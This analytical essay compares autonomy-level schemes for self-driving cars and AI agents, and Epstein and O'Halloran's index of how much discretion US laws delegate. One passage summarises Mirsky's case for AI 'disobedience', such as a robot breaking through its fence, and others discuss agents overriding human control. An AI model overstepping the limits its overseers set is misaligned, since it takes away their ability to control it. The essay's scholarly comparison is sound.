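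Implementation is slow. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government plans to put the statement to Parliament in 2027 and finish the remaining regulations by the second half of that year. The minister told Parliament that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). One draft principle would restrict a vehicle to its "authorised domain". This would make something much like the ODD a legal limit, so the law could distinguish the shuttle from the robotaxi even though both have the same SAE level.

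Wayve and Uber started autonomous rides in London in September 2026, according to Leggett's *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (2026). The city's politicians are still considering what to require of such services. The criteria for consent discussed in the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) include road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with emergency services. Hardly any of these can be judged from a vehicle's SAE level.

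### What drivers think the car will do

Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already get a self-driving car from a wide range of brands. At the time, not even a Level 3 car had reached the European market.

Some of those people may have been using "self-driving" loosely. SAE avoids the term because people apply it to anything from a car with no driver to one that does any part of the driving, and in the loosest sense the 92 percent were right. Either way, the confusion is dangerous if it leads the driver of a Level 2 car to stop watching the road, though a survey of beliefs doesn't measure how often that happens.

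Product names seem to make things worse. Harms and colleagues also found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". A 2019 review by Schram found "pilot" in the names of Level 2 functions in four out of ten vehicles. However, Tesla recently renamed its "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, links the change to the company's efforts to win regulatory approval.

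SAE's guiding principles include being useful to law, the media and public discourse, and SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) announced a chart meant to simplify the levels for consumers. Defenders of J3016 still argue that the public's confusion isn't a fair test of it, because SAE wrote it to give experts a common language. They are partly right, since marketing departments chose the product names and a standard can't stop them. But SAE also expects manufacturers to explain a feature's limits to drivers, for example in the owner's manual. When Kim and colleagues checked the manuals for six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, they found product names but no SAE levels.

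## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

The SAE levels are based on how a single task, driving, is divided between the driver and the vehicle. AI agents have no such common task, since the same agent might summarize a report and then reorganize a database. Levels for agents therefore need other criteria. Researchers have chosen different ones, so what moves an agent up a level varies between schemes, even when the level numbers look the same.

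*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early set of autonomy levels, though the paper is mainly about how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The levels describe the AI's role. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker; at level 2, a consultant that does substantial work when someone calls on it; at level 3, an equal collaborator; at level 4, an expert that leads the work; and at level 5, a fully autonomous agent.

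In their account, greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving instructor would want a car without automation even if fully self-driving cars were common.

Some of the examples seem to reflect expertise more than authority. Morris and colleagues cite the use of AI for scientific discoveries such as protein folding as an example of level 4, but a program that predicts a protein's shape has no power to act on its prediction. They also assume that a level 5 agent acts as people want and consults them when it should. An agent that behaves badly when left alone doesn't fit that description, even if its owner has given it just as much authority.

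### The user's role

Feng and colleagues instead ask what role the user still has. They follow one request through five levels, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it shares with the user are the same at every level. The tools let the model operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents.

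- At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and carries it out. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request, and offers code completions once the user starts working with data. It doesn't act until the user calls on it or approves a suggestion.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, giving the agent the reading and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part at any time.
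- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work or take over directly.
- At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and picks the datasets itself. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants approval for something, such as the format of the final report.
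- At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, including code and charts, from the original request. The user can read a log of its activity and shut it down with an emergency switch, but has no other control.

An agent moves up this scale when its user loses a way to intervene. Above level 2, the user can no longer count on being able to take over. Above level 3, the user no longer advises on the work, and above level 4, the user no longer approves actions. The scale is therefore a fairly good measure of one part of authority, the restrictions that depend on a human.

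A level 1 agent needs approval for every action it proposes, while a level 4 agent needs it only for consequential actions. Users can specify in advance which actions count as consequential, so one level 4 agent might need approval for every email and every changed file, while another needs it only for logins. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble recognizing which actions are consequential, and that bored users may approve actions without looking.

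Since only the user's role changes, the example supports their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer may have reasons apart from safety to limit a capable agent's autonomy. For example, someone practicing a foreign language learns little from an agent that does all the translating. The claim needs more care when the agent is weak, because removing every control gives it more autonomy but still won't make it produce a good report.

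Feng and colleagues leave an agent's set of tools out of their autonomy levels and treat it as a separate property, which they call "agency". The levels therefore don't measure which decisions an agent may make or how many.

They also define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI. In one of their examples, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent and so becomes that agent's user. The specialist could be at level 1, acting only on instructions, while the chatbot instructing it is at level 5. A low level for one agent in a chain thus doesn't guarantee that a human is involved, and anyone measuring the authority that humans have handed over would need the level of every agent in the chain.

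*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organization's own agents by risk, adopts all five levels of this scale. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the levels to 30 prominent products using public information. They put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. They put business platforms at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was setting up an agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running.

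Most of the products covered a range of the five levels. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user but asks before sensitive steps such as checkout, was rated level 2 to level 4. The "deep research" modes of chat assistants were rated level 3 to level 5. As with cars, the level describes the mode in use rather than the whole product.

### Certificates and a test for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifier would run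 its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

Each certificate would apply only to one model, set of tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing a database, the certificate would need renewing. A certificate would therefore be more informative than a level alone, much as a driving feature's level is more informative when given with the conditions in which the feature works. It still wouldn't show how much harm the agent could do with its tools.

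Other developers and agents could also read the certificate. Someone combining several agents would learn from it that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that a certifier could use to check an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a required score, it counts as level 5. Otherwise it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4, then with one who also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on until it passes. The user records the help given, and the evaluator uses this record to assign the level.

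The trouble is that the result depends on the required score. Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Help available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Approvals | 85% |
| Approvals and advice | 95% |

This agent is at level 5 if the required score is 65 percent, level 4 if it is 80 percent, and level 3 if it is 90 percent. Its design and permissions are the same in all three cases.

The test detects some design choices, because an agent built to wait for approval will get stuck in the first round. But it largely measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is close to the capability that Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. If a company lets a poor agent run unsupervised all day, the agent would still fail the first round and get a low level. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure but report no results from it, so these problems may be fixable.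 A certifier interested in authority would probably do better to test whether the agent stops when it is supposed to ask.

### Control of the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define five autonomy levels, adapted from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues. The levels are based on how much the model controls a program's flow, the order in which the program carries out its steps. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes this order in advance.

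1. A simple processor produces text that the program prints or stores. The model has no effect on what happens next.
2. A router chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. A tool-calling system chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next, using functions that people have provided.
5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

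They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the top level, because an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. They base this on a review of products, surveys, news coverage and research, which they used to work out how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. For example, they describe how errors build up over several steps, so a wrong choice of tool early on can spoil everything after it. This is a plausible reason for risk to rise with the level of autonomy, but they don't measure how fast it rises.

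Control over program flow is sometimes a poor guide to authority. Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to route each claim to "pay" or "reject". The model is only a router, on the second-lowest level, but it decides whether someone gets the money to rebuild a house. A multi-step agent that organizes vacation photos is two levels higher. The levels also don't depend on whether a person must approve each step.

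Program flow is visible in the code, so a rater using this approach doesn't have to guess how people will use the system.

### The range of tasks and the decision to hand back control

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to rank AI systems by the range of tasks they do without oversight. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it does one task by itself, and at A.2 it does several, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does all tasks without oversight.

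"All tasks" means all of driving for a car, but it's unclear what the full list would be for a general-purpose agent, so a rater has to decide which tasks to count. An agent that handles every step of booking travel could be rated A.4 or A.5 if the job is booking travel, but much lower if the job is everything a personal assistant does.

Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) also starts from driving and proposes levels 0 to 5, with examples mostly from robotics. A robot vacuum is at level 2 because it cleans by itself but needs a person when it meets a new obstacle. At level 3, the agent gains the power to decide when to hand control back to a human. An example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, though supervisors can override it, and a level 5 system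 manages a farm without oversight.

Moving to level 3 involves both permission and skill. The surgical robot must be allowed to continue without the surgeon, and it must be able to recognize when it cannot handle a situation.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied this scale to AI agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. They rated the agents at level 2, because the agents couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. The robot vacuum is also at level 2. The agents would have qualified for level 3 with the same permissions if they had been better at recognizing their limits. The scale is therefore misleading as a measure of authority, since an agent that can run commands but can't tell when to stop needs more supervision than its low level suggests.

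Mirsky mainly argues that agents should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic. At level 4, disobedience could mean breaking a constraint. If a fire started, for example, the warehouse robot might decide to break through its fence to get explosives out of the building. Anyone counting such a robot's restrictions would therefore overestimate how much the fence limits it.

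### Levels for assigning liability and approving actions

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The levels combine how broad the agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. These three factors cover more of an agent's authority than the user's role does, but they don't always rise together. For example, an agent with full access to the web may still have to wait for its user before every action.

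The policy brief proposes a rule of thumb, based on Britain's approach to automated vehicles, that liability falls mainly on users at levels 1 to 3 and shifts toward developers at levels 4 and 5, although its summary has the shift starting at level 3. The hope is that such a rule would encourage developers to keep their agents at a lower level by building in controls, such as requiring approval for financial transactions.

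A simpler scale comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include it in their survey of ways to evaluate agents. It has four steps:

- The system only makes recommendations.
- The system acts if a human approves.
- The system acts unless a human stops it.
- The system acts without human involvement.

This scale is close to the middle of Sheridan's, without the finer distinctions about reporting. It describes authority over a single action more clearly than most of the newer scales because each step changes what a human must or can do before the action goes ahead. As with Sheridan's scale, a rater would have to apply it to each type of action separately.

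### Four ratings instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile each system by rating its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the system's ability to affect its environment. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking a hard goal into many subgoals, to generating new goals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do, from a single game to everything a human mind can do.

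The efficacy rating comes from a grid based on how much the system can change its environment and what kind of environment that is. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output.

| Environment | Can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
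| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If we number the three rows and the three nonzero columns from 1 to 3, each rating in those columns equals its row number plus its column number, minus one. One step up in impact therefore raises the rating by as much as one step from simulated to mediated or from mediated to physical. The categories' order alone doesn't justify treating these steps as equal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the weights may need adjusting for different uses.

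The three environments also leave out actions that an agent takes directly on real computer systems. An agent that deletes a company's customer records, for example, isn't in a simulation, doesn't act through a human, and doesn't handle a physical object. Much of the authority that people now give to software is authority to take actions like this.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
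|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy level. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but can affect only a game, while Claude with tools can operate a computer. The efficacy rating reflects this difference, which is a good argument for using a profile rather than an autonomy level alone. The ratings apply to a particular setup, so adding tools to a model can change its profile even if the model stays the same.

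As with the four-function version of Sheridan's scale, some profiles can't be ranked. Waymo's car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality. This matters less for measuring authority, because generality and goal complexity describe a system's capabilities rather than its permissions. If we leave those two out, the car ranks higher, which seems right because it drives through traffic by itself. Efficacy also depends partly on how good the system is at changing its environment, so it doesn't measure permission alone.

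### Capability and permission as separate scores

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what a company allows it to do. In their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, they compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still has to ask first.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
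|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns or gives results when called | Does a small task each time a human calls on it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Advises, while humans take all the actions |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes set tasks | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Acts without approval of each step, within fixed limits |
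| 5 | Runs and adapts whole operations | Makes and carries out decisions within a policy |

Reviewers first assess the capability level, which sets the ceiling for permission. A C4 system can have at most A4. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone uses it. In short:

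permission level = the highest level that is no higher than the capability level and has acceptable risk

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at the company. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it can trace the cause of a gap and start a repair without step-by-step instructions. But a bad repair can corrupt other data, so the company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is irreversible.

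Scoring capability and permission separately avoids a problem with the other scales, which combine the two. A better model can raise the first system's capability score without changing its permission score, and the company can lower the system's permission from A3 to A2 without claiming that it has become less able. The permission score therefore comes much closer to measuring authority than most of the earlier levels do.

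The ceiling on permission is a sensible rule for a company deciding what to allow, but it is a weak point in a measure of authority because people do give systems more authority than the systems can handle. If a manager let a C2 forecasting system place orders by itself, the rule would still cap its recorded permission at A2, and the record would miss the mistake a regulator would most want to find. To describe the authority a system actually has, a rater would have to score permission without the ceiling and then compare that score with the capability score.

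The decisive judgment, whether a risk is acceptable, is also made outside the scales. Zheng and colleagues use ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires for it and suggest that other organizations use their own. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure with the same system and reach different permission levels. That may be reasonable, since their circumstances differ, but it means the procedure doesn't produce a standard answer.

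### The same number on different scales

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for one autonomy framework instead of several overlapping ones, and adopts its own six levels for scientific work. Its Level 5 requires a system to identify important problems and create new concepts and methods without human intervention, while Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale requires only that the agent does all the work and that the user can't step in except to switch it off.

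The next table compares the main proposals at level 3, or at the third level where the levels are not numbered. The last column applies each definition to a coding agent that edits files and runs tests by itself but asks its user before running risky commands.

| Proposal | What raises the level | An example at level 3 | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | A larger role for the AI | A chess program that a player trains with | 4 |
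| Feng and colleagues | A smaller role for the user | Google's Gemini Deep Research | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | More control over the program's flow | A chatbot that chooses a search tool and a query | Fourth or fifth of five |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | More tasks done without oversight | AlphaGo | A.3 |
| Mirsky | More independence, including when to hand back control | A surgical robot that stitches wounds | 2 or 3 |
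| Zheng and colleagues | More ability (C) or more permission (A) | ExxonMobil's data-repair system (A3) | C4, A3 |

Across the schemes, the coding agent's rating ranges from level 2 to the top of a scale, partly because the schemes count different things and partly because some definitions are ambiguous. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the agent reaches the top level if writing and running any new code is enough, but stays one level lower if the code has to go "beyond predefined constraints", a condition that appears in their text but not in their table of levels. On Mirsky's scale, its level depends on how well it recognizes problems that it can't solve.

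The names of the roles also conflict. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" at level 2 for an AI that a human calls on for help, while Feng and colleagues use it at level 3 for a user whom the AI calls on.

### Whether raters agree

None of these proposals appears to report how well independent raters agree when they assign the same agents to levels. The example ratings are mostly the proposers' own.

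The closest thing to a test of whether people agree on autonomy levels is the review of the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues had at least one other person review every entry and found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (less than 3 percent), which they settled by discussion. This is reassuring about the data as a whole, but it doesn't show how often people would agree on an autonomy level. The fields include simple facts such as prices and release dates, and a reviewer who sees an existing answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement.

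People who helped create the scales also helped apply them. Feng helped produce the index, and Mirsky co-wrote *Agents of Chaos*. They know what the definitions are supposed to mean, but outsiders with only the written descriptions may read them differently.

Some of the proposed levels are ambiguous. The index treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, a system that needs input only on critical decisions, as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But A.3 seems to fit level 3, where the user is a consultant, at least as well. Mirsky's example of level 1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing without approval, but Mirsky later describes checkers that correct errors without asking as level 1 too.

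Zheng and colleagues want levels clear enough that different reviewers reach the same conclusion about similar systems, since a company may use the result to approve a deployment or decide who is accountable. They leave it to future work to study how much reviewers' judgments vary.

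## The statutory discretion index

Scoring a law on Epstein and O'Halloran's discretion index takes dozens of small judgments, unlike assigning an AI agent an autonomy level, which takes one judgment about the whole system.

Epstein and O'Halloran built the index for an argument about American government. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must make the basic policy decisions and give agencies at least an "intelligible principle" to follow. In practice, courts have asked for very little, and by 1999 they had struck down legislation on this ground in only two cases, both from the New Deal. Critics such as the law professor David Schoenbrod wanted a stricter doctrine because they thought Congress was passing hard choices to unelected officials to escape blame. Epstein and O'Halloran thought part of this dispute was factual. If Congress gives power away without limits, its laws should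 contain large grants of power and few restrictions, and both can be counted.

### The laws and the summaries

The sample starts from a list of important laws that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled to study whether Congress passes fewer of them when different parties control Congress and the presidency. In his first sweep, Mayhew picked laws that the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* had featured in their year-end roundups. In his second, he added laws that historians and other observers later judged to be of lasting importance. The second sweep stopped in the early 1980s because books did not yet cover newer laws.

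Mayhew's list had 267 enactments from 1947 to 1990. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of the 1991–92 Congress, then dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws for which they couldn't find an adequate summary, leaving 257 laws.

The coders worked from summaries in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covered Congress, rather than from the laws themselves. The summaries listed each law's major provisions, so the publication's editors decided what counted as one. Laws in the sample have an average of 45 major provisions, with a range of 1 to 674.

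### Counting powers

For each major provision, the coder decides whether it gives the executive branch the power to decide something of substance. The delegation ratio, r, is the share of provisions that do:

r = provisions that delegate / all major provisions

A provision that lets an agency set a safety standard counts as delegation. A provision that specifies the exact words of a health warning, as Congress's 1970 cigarette law did for every pack, doesn't count because it leaves nothing of substance to decide. A provision that only tells an agency to write a report doesn't count either, because it gives the agency no power to change policy.

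Epstein and O'Halloran picture a law as a tree of decisions. For Social Security, the decision about who gets benefits and on what basis is at the top, and the decision about when to mail the checks is at the bottom. Congress makes the decisions at the top and as many of those below as it finds worthwhile, and the agency makes the rest. The delegation ratio estimates the agency's share of the tree, but it gives decisions near the top and bottom the same weight.

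The ratio r is also the share of a law's major provisions that delegate authority, not the number that do. The summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 has 136 major provisions, of which three delegated substantive authority, so r is about 0.02. A law whose only major provision delegates one power would have an r of 1, although it delegates fewer powers than the tax act. On average, r is 0.28, and a law has between 11 and 12 delegating provisions.

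### Fourteen types of constraint

The second half of the index covers the restrictions Congress attaches to these powers. Epstein and O'Halloran listed fourteen types of restriction after reviewing the research on congressional oversight and reading the legislation in the sample. The coder marks each type as present or absent in the law as a whole.

| Type of constraint | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
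|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Set procedures for making rules or deciding cases, beyond those in the general law on agency procedure | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | A duty to report on the agency's rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | An expiry date on some delegated power | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum, stated as a figure or a formula, on what the agency can allocate to an activity | 50% |
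| Exemptions | A group, product or interest that escapes part of the regulation for some period | 46% |
| Appointment limits | Limits on executive appointments, beyond the Senate's usual power to confirm them | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult someone, public or private, before acting | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | A way for people harmed by the agency's decision to appeal | 26% |
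| Compensations | Extra time or another concession for a group, industry or state that bears the costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power for Congress to cancel a regulation afterwards by itself | 13% |
| Legislative action required | Agency decisions that take effect only if Congress approves | 12% |
| Public hearings | An explicit requirement to hold them | 12% |
| Executive action required | Agency decisions that take effect only if the president or another agency approves | 11% |
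| Direct oversight | A review of the agency's work by an outsider, such as a government audit | 7% |

The average law contains between four and five of the fourteen types, and the most heavily constrained law has twelve.

A few of these are unusual restrictions on an agency. An exemption for small farms, for example, narrows what the agency can regulate but leaves it as free as before with everyone else. A reporting requirement can lower the score twice. It doesn't delegate, so it lowers r by adding to the total number of provisions, and if the report concerns the agency's rulemaking, it also counts as a constraint.

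### From two counts to one score

Let k be the number of types that appear in a law. Then k/14 is the constraint variation ratio, which is 0.31 on average.

The obvious way to combine the two ratios is to subtract one from the other. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of a round of international trade talks into American law, shows why that fails. Of its 59 major provisions, 24 delegate, and seven of the fourteen types of constraint appear. Subtracting gives:

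24/59 − 7/14 = 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09

A score below zero makes no sense for a law with 24 provisions that give the executive something to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore multiply the constraint variation ratio by the delegation ratio before subtracting it:

c = (k/14) × r

d = r − c = r × (1 − k/14)

For the trade act, c is 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.20, and d, the discretion index, is also about 0.20.

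They scale the constraints this way because it rules out negative scores, puts powers and constraints into the same units, and produces a continuous measure between 0 and 1. Each type of constraint removes one fourteenth of the power the law grants, so constraints can never remove more than that total, and a law that delegates nothing scores 0 no matter how many constraints it contains.

The scaling also treats every constraint as if it applied to every power. Suppose only one of the trade act's 24 delegating provisions had an expiry date. The formula would still reduce the other 23 by a fourteenth. The score would be the same if all 24 had expiry dates, because the coder marks each type of constraint only once. Later researchers have tried other ways of counting constraints.

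Provisions that have nothing to do with the agency can also change the score. If Congress had added six provisions to the trade act that fixed tariffs on particular goods and delegated nothing, r would have dropped to 24/65 and the discretion index from 0.20 to 0.18, even though the executive would have had the same powers under the same restrictions. That drop makes sense if we want to know how Congress and the executive divided up the policy in the law, which is what the theory behind the index is about, but not if we want to know how much power the executive received.

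### What equal weights assume

Consider two laws in which half the provisions delegate. The first has one constraint, which requires the agency to send Congress an annual report on new rules. The second also has one constraint, which prevents any of the agency's decisions from taking effect until Congress approves them. Both laws score 0.5 × 13/14, or 0.46, although the first agency can act as it likes as long as it reports its new rules and the second can do little more than make proposals.

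Most people would want to give congressional approval a larger weight, but it isn't obvious how much larger. Equal weights at least keep a researcher from picking weights that push the results in a convenient direction.

Fourteen such different constraints may not belong in one index. Epstein and O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* examines whether they do using factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between a set of items. In the classic example, pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, so a single factor can account for much of the pattern in their marks. Similarly, if laws that require hearings also tend to require reports and allow appeals, one factor, such as how tightly Congress wanted to hold the agency, could explain why, and it would be reasonable to summarize the constraints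 with one number.

Factor analysis helps decide whether to use one index or several, but it does little to justify the weights. It gives each item a loading, which measures how closely the item follows the common factor. A type of constraint therefore gets a high loading if it tends to appear alongside the others, whether or not it restricts the agency much. A requirement for congressional approval could get a low loading because Congress sees little need for other procedures once it has kept the final say. The common factor could also be the length of the law, since a long law has more room for every type of constraint. Justifying the weights would require separate evidence about how much each type changes what agencies can do.

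### How much discretion the laws give

The average discretion score is 0.18 in the 1999 article, though the 1997 manuscript of the book has slightly different averages. The average delegation ratio is 0.28, so by this formula constraints remove about a third of what Congress delegates.

In 31 of the 257 laws, at least half of the provisions delegate authority, but only nine laws have a discretion score above 0.5. Twenty-five laws score 0.

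The published averages give slight evidence that laws delegating more also tend to contain more types of constraint. If delegation and constraints were uncorrelated, the average discretion score would be 0.284 × (1 − 0.310), or 0.196. The actual average is 0.183, which implies a correlation of about 0.33 between the delegation ratio and the constraint variation ratio. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a law that delegates nothing has little to constrain, but it still fits Epstein and O'Halloran's view that Congress rarely hands over power without conditions.

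They also take the low average as evidence against the critics, but the index can't support that conclusion. Scores depend on how finely Congressional Quarterly divided up each law and on how many types of constraint are on the list, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean that Congress kept 82 percent of the power. Dropping the four rarest types from the list, for example, would reduce the denominator from 14 to 10 and change the scores, even though the laws stayed the same. Comparing one law or period with another is much safer, because the same arbitrary choices apply to both.

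Several large tax laws are at the bottom of the scale. The coders found no delegation in the 71 major provisions listed in the summary of the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, or in the 80 listed in the summary of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981. Epstein and O'Halloran explain this by the political value of tax breaks. A legislator can aim a tax break at a particular company or industry and take credit for it, which would be difficult if an agency made the decision.

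Two laws have the highest score, 1: a 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American Program and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which cleared the way for a draft lottery. A law scores 1 only if it delegates in every major provision and contains none of the fourteen constraints, which is much easier for a short law than a long one. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 come next with 0.93, or 13/14, the score of a law that delegates in every major provision and has one type of constraint.

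Most of the other high scorers deal with pollution, health, education or defense. The 1970 Clean Air Act is not in the article's top twelve, although *Delegating Powers* puts it near the high-discretion end of the range because it let the Environmental Protection Agency decide which pollution controls were "best". The Act is probably missing because each delegating provision adds the same amount to the delegation ratio, however broad the power it grants.

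### A second look at the zeros

Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, checked whether any major laws delegate nothing to agencies. They searched the full text of significant laws from 1947 to 2016 and used a database of regulations that agencies had issued. More than 99 percent of the laws contained some delegation.

Their *Online Appendices* quote passages from laws that Epstein and O'Halloran had scored 0. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 lets the Treasury Secretary authorize banks to receive tax payments, on conditions the Secretary sets. A 1948 tax law lets officials decide how taxpayers should signal their consent. These powers are real but almost clerical, so a summary of major provisions would understandably omit them.

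Other passages are harder to dismiss. Under the Social Security Amendments of 1954, the Secretary sets the criteria for whether someone has done "substantial services" in a business, a decision that seems to have financial consequences.

The cigarette law is somewhere in between. Congress decided much of the detail itself, down to the date on which broadcast advertising had to stop, but it also allowed the Federal Trade Commission to issue rules on tobacco advertising after July 1, 1971, provided that it notifies Congress. This power has some substance, though the commission already had it and the law only suspended it for a while. Clouser McCann and Shipan also suggest that the law empowers the Department of Justice, because its lawyers decide whether a warning label is "conspicuous" enough to avoid a lawsuit. By that standard, nearly any law with a penalty delegates, and the distinction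 between laws that delegate and laws that don't stops being useful.

So the two findings are mostly compatible. A score of 0 means that the coders found no delegation among the major provisions in a law's summary, while the full text almost always leaves someone something to decide. The check still shows that the low end of the scale is less exact than it appears and that the scores depend heavily on the summaries. The summaries also affected which laws were included. The 1947 act that sent aid to Greece and Turkey let the president make any rules "necessary and proper" to carry it out, but it is missing from the 257 laws because its summary was inadequate.

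The *Online Appendices* list the Selective Service amendments and the Inter-American appropriation as laws that Epstein and O'Halloran coded as delegating nothing, whereas the article gives both the maximum score. The discrepancy doesn't affect the quoted passages, but it is a reason to be careful with the lists.

### Changes from 1947 to 1992

Discretion fluctuated over the period but generally declined. It was high in the 1960s, during the social legislation of the Kennedy and Johnson years, and low in the 1980s. Epstein and O'Halloran note that scholars' worries about delegation roughly tracked these changes. Theodore Lowi, writing about the government of the late 1960s, feared that delegation would keep expanding without control. By the late 1980s, political scientists were writing about how carefully Congress limited it.

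Discretion declined because the number of constraints rose, while the share of provisions that delegate stayed fairly constant. Epstein and O'Halloran attribute this to government growing more complicated while the number of legislators stayed the same. Legislators could not watch every agency themselves, so they gave interest groups, courts and other officials more ways to do it.

This is plausible, but the number of constraints could also have risen because important laws became longer, even if Congress restricted each power no more than before. The formula counts a type of constraint in full if it appears anywhere in a law, so a law with 200 provisions has many more chances to include each type than a law with ten. Separating the two explanations would require counting the constraints on each power.

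### Divided government and other predictors

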